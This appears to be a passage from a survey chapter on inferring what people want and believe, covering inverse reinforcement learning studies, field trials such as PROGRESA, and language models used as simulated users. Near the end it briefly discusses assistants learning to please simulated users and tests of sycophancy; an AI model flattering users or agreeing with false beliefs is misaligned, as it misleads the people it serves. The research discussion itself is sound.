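The method worked well on simulated users. In one test, the researchers used 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. A version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a method that visited the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often chose mazes in which the walls blocked every goal. A user there wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same to her. In another test, all the environments revealed the same information about the rewards, so choosing between them gave no advantage.

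#### Users who do not fit the assumption

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to people who don't act optimally for their true rewards, provided their actions are optimal for some nearby reward function that is the same in every environment. The inferred rewards then lead to plans about as good as the person's own behaviour, and more demonstrations cannot remove the remaining error. If we have the noise level wrong, the limit on this error grows with the square of the mismatch.

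This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about what she is trying to achieve, but not a reader who fits the page model and hasn't noticed that the "news" button now opens the video page. She keeps pressing it 73 percent of the time, as the button model predicts. The method would lead us to infer that she enjoys pressing the button, and more visits would strengthen this conclusion. To avoid the mistake, we need to know where she thinks the button leads.

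### Finding out where people think their actions lead

We can learn what someone believes by giving her a goal. Suppose the app's two buttons have swapped pages and we ask the reader to open the news. If she presses "news", she probably hasn't noticed the swap, and if she presses "video", she probably has. Once we know whether she has noticed, we can infer what she enjoys from her free choices.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed an early method of this kind for harder tasks, such as steering a vehicle. They assume that the person follows the softmax rule, that her beliefs stay the same throughout, and that we know the reward function $R_i$ of every training task $i$. The method looks for the beliefs $b(s' \mid s,a)$ about where actions lead that make her actions most probable,

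$$\max_{b}\ \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where the inner sum covers the actions observed in task $i$. Her policy $\pi_i$ follows from these beliefs and the reward function $R_i$ by the softmax rule. Each task has its own long-run values, but all of them share the same beliefs. An exact solution is often too hard to compute, so the algorithm adjusts the beliefs and values together and applies a penalty whenever the values don't follow from the beliefs and rewards.

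One task is not enough to identify what a user believes each button does. If she presses "news" when we ask for the news, she might believe that every button opens the news. Asking her to open a video as well would test this. Reddy and colleagues found that simulated users' beliefs became easier to recover as the number of tasks increased. Assuming that people know which actions are possible but confuse which control does what also helped when the simulated beliefs were close to the truth. Estimating beliefs and rewards together, without known tasks, worked much less well.

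#### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a task with a known goal. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they believed the game ran more slowly than it did.

The researchers then used these beliefs to help the players. For each key press, the program worked out where the player seemed to expect the craft to go, and fired whichever thrusters would take the craft closest to that point. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

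This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held them. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone. Someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly could play much like someone who thought the game was slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the true rules but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could pause the game and ask players where the craft will be in two seconds. A player with false beliefs should get this wrong even with plenty of time to think.

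#### Inferring beliefs that change over time

Inverse rational control, by contrast, uses a single task. It treats the person's or animal's changing belief as a hidden state, and alternates between estimating that belief at each moment and adjusting the parameters that govern it. Wu and colleagues based their two-box task on foraging experiments that neuroscientists already use.

The task is informative partly because an animal that has just opened a box knows it is now empty, so how soon it returns depends on how quickly it thinks food will reappear. If we ignore the colours, an animal with accurate beliefs that opens the first simulated box once food is at least 50 percent likely would return after five time steps. The simulated animal, which has false beliefs, would return after four. However, an animal with accurate beliefs that opens the box at 40 percent would also return after four.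 The colours help to separate these explanations because they change the animal's expectations between visits.

### How far ahead people look

A model of what people want also needs an assumption about how far ahead they plan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let that distance vary with the situation. They train several planners that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. A second program learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They apply this method to records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game.

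| Correct predictions of people's next action | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The model with varying foresight predicted people's actions better than the other models with a reward function. In the road-crossing task, however, a single planner with limited foresight accounted for 6 of the 10 percentage points of improvement, so much of the gain came from limiting foresight rather than varying it. Direct imitation still predicted best in both tasks.

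The estimates of foresight are less reliable than the predictions. In the driving game, Kim and colleagues measured how a person's foresight changed near another car. When they retrained the model from different random starting points, the estimates agreed only weakly, at 0.17 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More impulsive people showed a larger increase in foresight near other cars, but in the road-crossing task the relationship went the other way and was not statistically clear.

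One proposed test puts the same person under time pressure, which other studies have found to shorten planning. If the estimates measure how far ahead the person plans, they should fall. A fall would be stronger evidence of this than another improvement in fit, because a model that only imitates the person's usual behaviour would give no basis for predicting the change.

### When none of the listed models is true

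The information formula assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, the procedure can still assign one of them a probability close to 1.

Suppose the reader fits the page model, but the redesigned "news" button makes her curious, and she presses it on 60 of her next 100 visits. The button model predicted 73 presses and the page model 31, so Bayes' rule favours the button model by almost a million to one, even though it is the wrong model of what she enjoys. We can detect the problem by checking the button model's prediction against the result. If that model were true, the number of presses would usually be within about 9 of 73, so 60 is suspiciously low.

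Pooling data from different people can cause a similar error. If half of readers fit the button model and half fit the page model, readers as a whole will press "news" 52 percent of the time on average, which neither model predicts. Separate records for each reader would reveal the two groups.

A system that writes new theories can add to the list of candidates, but it cannot cover every possibility. AutoCog's theories can use only the ratings, the experts' accuracies and the person's earlier choices, so they could not represent someone who chose quickly because she was bored. Including some randomly chosen tests also helps, because the tests that best separate two models may all be of one kind, and an error that affects both models may show up only on other kinds.

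### When the test changes the behaviour

A second problem is that the experiment itself can change readers' behaviour, as it did with the curious reader. Others might avoid a button that has surprised them, or try to work out what the designers want. These reactions can be temporary, so it helps to check whether the rate of pressing changes over the following weeks.

A control group would check for novelty effects more directly. We could change the colour of the "news" button for some readers without changing where it leads. The button and page models both predict that these readers will keep pressing it 73 percent of the time. If the rate rises to 80 percent, some of the response in the main experiment is probably a reaction to novelty. The control would not measure reactions to the new destination, such as annoyance at finding videos behind a button marked "news".

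Results from a laboratory task may not carry over to ordinary life. AutoCog's participants earned 80 cents for a few minutes of choosing between imaginary products. They also saw each expert's accuracy as a percentage, which shoppers rarely do. The experiments are good evidence about how people combine such numbers, but an assistant that helps someone buy a washing machine would need to be tested on real purchases.

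### The cost to the user

Experiments take people's time, and some make a product worse while they last. Valentin and colleagues see this as an ethical reason to choose informative tests, since a badly designed one takes people's time but yields little information. Adaptive tests can reduce the burden. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes a method that chooses each question based on the person's previous answers, aiming to use as few questions as possible.

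Swapping the two buttons gives about 2.8 times as much information per visit as redirecting one, but if it annoys the reader more than 2.8 times as much, redirecting one gives more information for the same annoyance. Neither test is worth running if the result would not change what the assistant does.

Some tests do harm if one of the rival models is true. To find out whether a reader checks the news out of anxiety or an interest in politics, an app could send her an alarming headline and see how often she comes back. This might distinguish the models well, but it would distress her if she is anxious. A safer test is to offer her an alert that goes off only if what she fears happens. If she reads out of anxiety and trusts the alert, she should open the app less often. If she reads out of interest, she should keep reading. She can decline the offer, and if the anxiety model is right, the test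 itself gives her the help she needs.

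## Records of real use and field trials

Companies often have records of millions of choices people made in ordinary life, which can be studied without taking up users' time. But nobody designed the conditions to test competing models. A reader opens her news app when she feels like it, and the app shows her the articles it predicts she will open. If the "news" button has always led to the news page, even ten years of records contain no case that distinguishes a model in which she wants to press the button from one in which she wants to see the page.

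Even when conditions vary, they may vary for a reason connected with the user. If an app sends most of its alerts to people who already open it often, alerts will seem to make people open it more. A randomised experiment removes this link between alerts and existing habits, which remains in ordinary records.

### A forgetting rate that did not measure forgetting

Kostanian and Beklaryan compared designed and undesigned conditions using a model of learning and forgetting. Unlike Bayesian knowledge tracing, it lets a student know a topic partly. Her mastery $k$ lies between 0 and 1. If we leave out the effect of practising one topic on another, it changes at the rate

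$$\frac{dk}{dt}=A\,(1-e^{-\alpha p})(1-k)-\Lambda k.$$

Here $p$ is how intensively she practises, $A$ is the largest effect practice can have, $\alpha$ sets how soon extra practice stops helping, and $\Lambda$ is her forgetting rate.

A schedule with a complete rest and practice at two intensities reveals all three parameters. During the rest, only forgetting changes her mastery, so if it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in ten days, $\Lambda$ must be 0.069 per day. Practice at one intensity reveals only the product $A(1-e^{-\alpha p})$, but a second intensity separates the two factors. If doubling the intensity multiplies the effect by 1.5, then $e^{-\alpha p}$ is 0.5 at the lower intensity, and $A$ is twice the effect there.

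Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that having a learner rest and practise each topic separately, at varying intensity, is enough to identify a two-topic model. In simulations without noise, they recovered the model's parameters to within rounding error. This assumes we can observe mastery directly. Errors of 0.01 in measured mastery led to errors of 18 percent in the parameters, and errors of 0.05 made the estimates useless.

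They then fitted the model to the answers of 25,000 students on 39 topics from Junyi, a public set of learning records. The estimated forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics, but four controls showed that the rates did not measure forgetting. Researchers in this field often treat such a correlation as evidence that a parameter means what its name suggests, and it seems plausible that students forget hard topics faster.

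In the first control, Kostanian and Beklaryan shuffled each student's answers into a random order and refitted the model. Forgetting happens over time, so shuffling should destroy any evidence of it. In the run they tested, the correlation was 0.85 before shuffling and 0.83 afterwards.

For the second, they fitted basic Bayesian knowledge tracing, which does not model forgetting. Its slip rate correlated with difficulty at 0.80, so a much older model with a differently named parameter gave almost the same result.

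The third control used actual elapsed time, whereas the original model had counted time in answers. The researchers could then compare the estimated rates with how quickly accuracy fell as the gaps between answers grew. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.49 with this direct measure of forgetting, but still 0.79 with difficulty. The fourth control removed the elapsed times again, and the correlation with measured forgetting was 0.50, so the times had contributed nothing to it.

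#### What the parameter had encoded

When a student practises steadily, the model's mastery settles at

$$k^*=\frac{a}{a+\Lambda}, \qquad a=A(1-e^{-\alpha p}).$$

The estimated forgetting rates ranged from 0.031 to 0.085 per step. With $a=0.1$, the lowest rate gives a mastery of 0.76 and the highest gives 0.54. A high forgetting rate can therefore make the model predict many wrong answers on a topic, whether or not anyone forgets it. Difficulty was the share of wrong answers in the same records, so a strong correlation between difficulty and forgetting rate was almost inevitable.

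The model also had a separate difficulty parameter for each topic, which could account for the same differences between topics. When Kostanian and Beklaryan gave all the topics one shared forgetting rate, the model predicted students' answers just as accurately as before.

The researchers also kept the students' real practice schedules but replaced the answers with simulated ones. In one version, every topic had the same true forgetting rate, yet the estimated rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. In another, the true rates varied independently of difficulty, and the estimates correlated at 0.69 with difficulty but only 0.18 with the true rates. Most of the original correlation of 0.83 therefore came from the schedule and the structure of the model, though the researchers could not explain the rest.

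The students probably did forget, since their accuracy fell from 75 percent after gaps of less than an hour to 59 percent after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4 percent of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so those answers had little influence on the fit. Collecting more records with the same mix of gaps would not raise that share, but scheduling a few breaks would.

#### Two cheap checks

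Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend that anyone interpreting a fitted parameter at least run the shuffle and simple-baseline controls. Both are easy to adapt. Suppose we estimate a news reader's anxiety from how much sooner she returns after an alarming headline. For the shuffle control, we would randomly reassign the headlines to her sessions and refit the model. If her estimated anxiety hardly changes, it cannot depend on how she reacts to headlines. For the baseline control, we would compare how well readers' estimated anxiety and their number of daily app opens each correlate with their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. If the estimate correlates with the scores but app opens correlate just as well, that correlation is no reason to prefer the more elaborate estimate.

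A shuffle check is informative only if the data could have revealed the parameter. Kostanian and Beklaryan tested this on simulated students with well-designed schedules. With the parameter values they had first planned, forgetting hardly affected the answers, and the method failed to recover it with or without shuffling. When they chose values that made forgetting visible, the estimated and true rates had a correlation of 0.40 in the original order and 0.03 after shuffling, after allowing for difficulty. A parameter that passes the check may still be mislabelled, since shuffling shows only that it depends on order.

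### Route preferences from 110 million trips

Rawat and Rust believe that *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Each state is a stretch of road, each action is a turn, and every turn carries a penalty until the traveller arrives. The researchers fitted these penalties to 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million others from the same two weeks. The largest model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for almost every connection in the road network.

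The main result is a 16 to 24 percent improvement in route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, compared with a method that picks the fastest route after hand-set penalties for things like U-turns. The average overlap between recommended and actual routes rose less, from 69 to 72 percent. The 24 percent figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent.

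These results are good evidence that the model predicts routes better than the older method under similar conditions, but weaker evidence about what travellers want. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some people may have taken a route because the app suggested it. The study also measured agreement with past choices, not whether people were happier with the new routes.

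Some of the inferred rewards clearly did not describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for it. The method recorded the drivers' knowledge that the road was open as a liking for it. This reward improves recommendations while the gate stays open, but if someone closed it, the model would keep sending drivers there until it had new data.

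The researchers acknowledge that many reward functions can produce the same routes. The offsetting change that links the button and page models works here too. If we add 5 to the penalty for every turn into a certain street and subtract 5 from the penalty for every turn out of it, without making any penalty negative, travellers choose the same routes. But if the city opened a new turn into the street, that turn would not have the added 5, and the two versions would predict different amounts of traffic.

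The records also provide little evidence of how travellers plan. The researchers compared a planner that considers only the best route after each turn, one that weighs all possible routes, and one that weighs all routes for a limited number of turns and only the best one after that. With the most detailed rewards, the planners' exact-match rates in the test cities were 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 percent, respectively. The researchers suggest that the third may be closest to how people think, but its lead of 0.2 percentage points over the second is weak support for that.

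### Longer sessions from enjoyment or impulse

Some platforms constantly run randomised tests, so they can easily vary conditions. But the tests can't distinguish rival models if they measure only outcomes that the models predict identically. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse this case using the model behind the interest and impulse explanations of the news reader. They attribute the interest to a forward-looking self and the impulses to a separate, impulsive one. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as what the user really wants, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

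Suppose a platform tests three changes to a news feed. The first makes the reader's interest last longer. The second makes the feed more gripping, so she keeps reading on impulse more often. The third spreads the same news over more items, so her interest lasts longer but each item is worth less. As before, $q$ stands for lasting interest, $p$ for impulse and $v$ for the average value of an item. Unless the table gives another value, the time she spends on each item would again be worth 1 to her elsewhere.

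| | Original feed | More interesting | More gripping | More drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$, $p$ and $v$ | 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 0.8, 0.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.8, 4 | 0.8, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Average items per session | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Items she wanted, on average | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average net benefit of a visit | 5 | 14 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average net benefit of a 12-item session | 14 | 29.5 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
| She visits only if her time is worth less than | 2.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

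All three changes look equally successful in the records of session lengths, although only the first leaves her better off.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the strength of the impulse, the feed with the longest sessions is always the one whose net benefit is zero. For this reader, the net benefit is zero at an average of eight items. Her recorded use would rise steadily until the day she quit.

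Based on the lower rows of the table, the platform could also ask people how worthwhile a session was and compare the answers for short and long sessions. Longer sessions should get better ratings if the feed is more interesting, but if it is more gripping, ratings should peak at three or four items and then fall. The platform could also ask how many items people had wanted to read. That would identify the gripping feed but not the drawn-out one, because readers of the drawn-out feed want the extra items once they are there.

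Counting visitors would distinguish the more interesting feed from the other two, because readers differ in what their time is worth. The more interesting feed should attract some people who used to stay away, while either of the others should cause some existing readers to leave. The platform has to include the people who left in its comparison, since the sessions of those who remain will look excellent. The test assumes that readers can predict how a visit will go.

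Design changes provide further evidence. If automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, people probably watch gossip more on impulse. If more people choose to add break reminders as their sessions grow longer, the extra time is probably unwelcome. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that such conclusions depend on the designer's assumptions about what each feature does. They did not test their theoretical analysis on data from a platform.

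### Field trials as a held-out test

A *held-out test* checks a model's predictions against data that its makers did not use to fit it. The Google Maps study tested its model on later trips, but the conditions had hardly changed. A harder test would hold out data collected under a new policy.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes an early example by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise. In 1982, a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire. The economists fitted models to earlier records and forecast how many workers would accept. A model of workers who plan ahead forecast the effect better than a purely descriptive one. But the firm had not assigned the bonus at random, so other changes in the same year could have affected retirements.

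Todd and Wolpin used a randomised trial of PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families in rural Mexico to keep their children in school. The trial covered 320 villages with the programme and 186 without it. Monthly payments rose from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 255 for a girl and 225 for a boy in ninth grade. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to families in the villages without the programme, and to families in the other villages before payments began. They then predicted attendance under the subsidy and compared the prediction with actual attendance. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the published version, uses the same design.

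#### Predicting a subsidy from wages

School was free, so no family in the data used for fitting had ever faced a different price. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn. In the simplest case, with one child and no planning ahead, suppose that schooling is worth $m$ pesos to the average family and that this value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the child could earn $w$ and the subsidy is $b$, the probability of attendance is

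$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+b-w}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of 200 pesos therefore has the same effect as a wage that is 200 pesos lower. If attendance is 60 percent where children could earn 800 pesos and 70 percent where they could earn 600, the subsidy should raise attendance in the first place from 60 to 70 percent.

The effect of adding to a reward was one of the safe predictions in Kalouptsidi and colleagues' analysis, provided that we know the amount added on the user's own scale. Here we can get that scale from wages if families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages, and if wages differ for reasons unrelated to how much families value school.

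In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, work (from age 12) or stay at home. The couple plans ahead until the wife is 59, and preferences differ between three types of family. Todd and Wolpin chose the form of the parents' preferences partly by how well it fitted the data, so a good fit to the same data would have been weak evidence for the model.

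#### What the model got right and wrong

The table shows school attendance in the villages with the subsidy, in the first year of payments.

| Children | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Girls aged 12–15, behind in school | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Boys aged 12–15, behind in school | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| Girls aged 13–15, behind but finished sixth grade | 58.7% | 51.5% |
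| Boys aged 13–15, behind but finished sixth grade | 66.7% | 58.3% |

The first four predictions are very close. A baseline that assumes attendance stays the same as the year before would have predicted 62.9 percent for all girls aged 12 to 15 and 69.5 percent for the boys. The model did much worse for older children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, overestimating their attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points.

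Predicting the effect of the subsidy is harder than predicting the level of attendance. Todd and Wolpin ran the fitted model with and without the subsidy, and it predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance at ages 12 to 15 by about 11 to 12 percentage points for both sexes. The trial showed a rise of 8 to 12 points for girls but only 3 to 7 for boys, depending on the method of comparison. The predicted levels with the subsidy were still accurate, partly because the model underestimated attendance without it, which offset the overestimated effect. In the villages without the subsidy, the model predicted attendance that year of 61.8 percent for girls and 68.8 percent for boys, but the actual figures were 66.5 and 72.5 percent.

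The model's error for boys may be partly due to chance. The comparison involved about 260 boys in villages with the subsidy and 180 in villages without it, so the margin of error was at least 8 points either way. The sample included only families without farms of their own, and among all families in the trial, the effects on boys and girls were similar. The trial also could not have measured the effect on girls precisely enough to reject many other models, so the close match for girls is weaker evidence than it looks.

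Another possible problem is that families in the villages without the programme may have kept their children in school because they expected to join it later. Todd and Wolpin argue against this because officials took care not to tell those families about the plans, and because the model fitted about equally well before and after the programme began elsewhere.

#### How far the success extends

Many simpler models would also predict a rise in attendance if they treated a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages. The trial therefore supports that assumption more than it supports the details of how couples plan their families.

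Todd and Wolpin also simulated policies that nobody had tried. They predicted that 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would increase schooling by only about a fifth as much as the actual programme, at nine times the cost. They also predicted that a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would raise the share of children who finish it by about ten percentage points, but slightly reduce the number who finish sixth grade. The second prediction depends heavily on how far ahead parents look and how they choose between their children, and one year of monthly payments provides little evidence about either.

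Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the same trial but included families who received the subsidy in the data used to fit their model. As Todd and Wolpin explain, this meant that an earlier version of the model did not have to assume that subsidy money affects schooling in the same way as money children earn. But data used to fit a model can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

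A news platform could get some of both benefits by dividing its data. It could fit the interest and impulse models to most of its randomised tests and hold back one test of a feature, such as break reminders, that does not appear in the fitting data. If its analysts recorded each model's predictions for session lengths and visitor numbers before looking at the results, they could not adjust the less accurate model afterwards to make it fit.

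## Language models that stand in for users

Field trials are slow, and each new version of an assistant would need another one. So many developers test assistants on simulated users played by a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The simulated users in earlier sections followed rules researchers wrote. A language model is also a predictive user model, because it gives a probability for everything the user might say next. But nobody wrote down its mechanism, and it has no separate reward function, planner or internal model that we could look up.

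### How a language model plays a user

A well-known example is τ-bench, which tests AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop. For each task, a language model plays a customer whose goal is described in its prompt, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) explains that the prompt also tells the model to reveal information gradually, not to make things up, and to stop only once it reaches the goal. The agent talks to this simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the database is in the right state.

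Other researchers give the language model a profile based on a real person's earlier session, or train it on messages that real users wrote.

Simulated users are cheap, and developers can use them to test every new version of an assistant on the same tasks. Developers also use simulated users in training, by rewarding the assistant for conversations that go well. Errors in the simulator can do more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant may learn to please simulated users in ways that don't work on people.

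### Three standards of fidelity

A simulator can resemble real users in three ways:

- *Reply fidelity* means that, given a real conversation so far, its next message resembles what the person would write.
- *Population fidelity* means that, over many conversations, simulated users show each kind of behaviour as often as real users do.
- *Effect fidelity* means that when the assistant behaves differently, simulated users change their behaviour as much as real users would.

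Developers who compare assistants need effect fidelity most, because the assistants they compare behave differently. Meeting the other two standards doesn't guarantee it.

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Complain after a good answer | 10% | 20% |
| Complain after a bad answer | 30% | 20% |
| Complain overall | 20% | 20% |
| Most likely reaction to any answer | No complaint | No complaint |

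The simulated users complain as often as real ones overall, and each complaint may sound like a person's. If we use the simulator's most likely reaction to predict each real user's, the prediction will always be "no complaint" and will be right 80 percent of the time. A model with the true rates would be no more accurate.

Now suppose the developers improve the assistant so that only one answer in ten is bad. Real users would complain 12 percent of the time, but simulated users would still complain 20 percent of the time. The developers would conclude that the improvement had made no difference.

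In this example, they could find the fault by sorting their existing records into good and bad answers. They could not do this if the new assistant did something no earlier version had done. Predicting how users would react to the new behaviour would then be counterfactual.

### How simulated populations differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

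The simulated customers were easier to serve. The agent completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with them, compared with 63.6 percent with people. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from the language model GPT-4o. People were polite in 15 percent of their messages, and GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and to blame the agent less.

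The researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe how customers talk, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares customers' ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. That score averages very different results, such as 88 for reactions to problems and 45 for style. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote another simulator's prompt to correct known faults. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

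They also found that the database check was a poor guide to what customers thought. People judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. So a simulator could reproduce the agent's official success rate exactly and still be wrong about whether customers were satisfied.

#### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

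*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, 24 simulators received the user's goal and pursued it with an assistant. A language model then described how each real or simulated user had behaved, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

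They measured the difference between the real and simulated shares of these groups with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The smallest difference between real and simulated users was 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. The simulator closest to real users on writing was trained on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations.

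Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came closest on coding, rarely imitated terse, businesslike users and too often produced enthusiastic ones who thanked the assistant. One possible cause is *post-training*, the stage at which developers turn a language model into a helpful assistant. Mehri and colleagues found that a small model matched real writers better before post-training than after. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) draws the same conclusion from 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments.

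Part of the measured gap may come from the assistant. The simulated users talked to a different assistant than the real users did, and people might also have behaved differently with it.

Mixing simulators can improve population fidelity. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the difference on coding to 0.226. But mixing would not make up for a lack of effect fidelity in both simulators. If neither complains more after a bad answer, a random mixture of them won't either.

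### How simulated users respond to the assistant

#### Customers who lose interest

Chen studied customers who could lose interest in buying, unlike the people in the τ-bench comparison, who had been assigned goals such as buying a flight. Chen used data from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of the conversations.

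Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points and had a simulator write the parent's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for parents who later paid and 0.40 points higher for those who did not. Among the non-buyers, 25 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. When one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

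Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested nearly removed the average error. But its messages were now 0.10 points too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 points too reluctant for buyers, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator still could not identify which users should lose interest.

A perfect simulator could show a similar gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately lost interest and the other will buy. A simulator given only the conversation cannot distinguish them. If it correctly gives each kind of reply half the time, its replies will seem too keen for the parent who leaves and too reluctant for the one who buys. To find out how much of the gap comes from faults in the simulator, we would need to know how well anyone could predict the outcome from the same conversations.

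The responses to sales tactics are better evidence because that comparison doesn't group parents by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real parents seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75 percent of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4 and 5 percent. An agent trained on these simulated parents could learn to pitch too often. But the sales agent chose when to pitch, so the data don't show how other parents would have responded.

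#### Users who push back

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) tested effect fidelity more directly. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. The main comparison used 1,777 conversations, but the Claude models wrote replies for only 200 of them. Real users pushed back at almost the same rates in those 200 as in the full set.

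| Share of replies that push back | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6 |

Sonnet pushed back far more often than real users did, but responded to a challenge about as strongly. Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to that of real users, but a challenge did not change it. A developer who chose a simulator by its overall rate of pushback would choose Luna, even though Sonnet is better for testing how users react to disagreement.

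Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When a language model judged the assistant's position to be wrong, Luna pushed back after 49 percent of challenges and 58 percent of endorsements. When it judged the position to be right, the figures were 21 and 16 percent. Real users' rates differed by only about 5 points between right and wrong positions. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken.

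This matters for tests of *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with users even when those users are wrong. Such tests need a simulated user who sticks to a false belief, but Luna often corrects the belief on its own.

The size of Luna's shortfall depends on how we classify its replies. After a challenge, 21 percent of them were claims that the assistant had misunderstood the request. If 30 to 50 percent of those claims count as pushback, which Huang considers plausible, the shortfall shrinks from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and if all of them do, it disappears. Reclassifying them does not remove the dependence on whether the assistant was right.

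Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its rate of pushback closer to theirs but did not make it respond to challenges. A different prompt, which told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a difference of 12 points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. But this prompt described the behaviour Huang was testing, so it may not improve Luna's responses to other changes in the assistant.

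### Testing the tests

A simulator's high score is informative only if a bad simulator would score lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked this in November by giving simulators ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent over others. The simulations started from real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as apps, games and designs.

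Of the four sets of measures adapted from earlier studies, two detected six of the faults each, one detected five, and the behavioural part of the index from the τ-bench comparison detected none. None of the four detected favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked.

The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure flagged it. The measures were much worse at separating individual sound conversations from faulty ones. With a cut-off that accepted 5 percent of conversations with faults in the user's goals, requirements or manner, the best measure accepted only 10 percent of sound ones.

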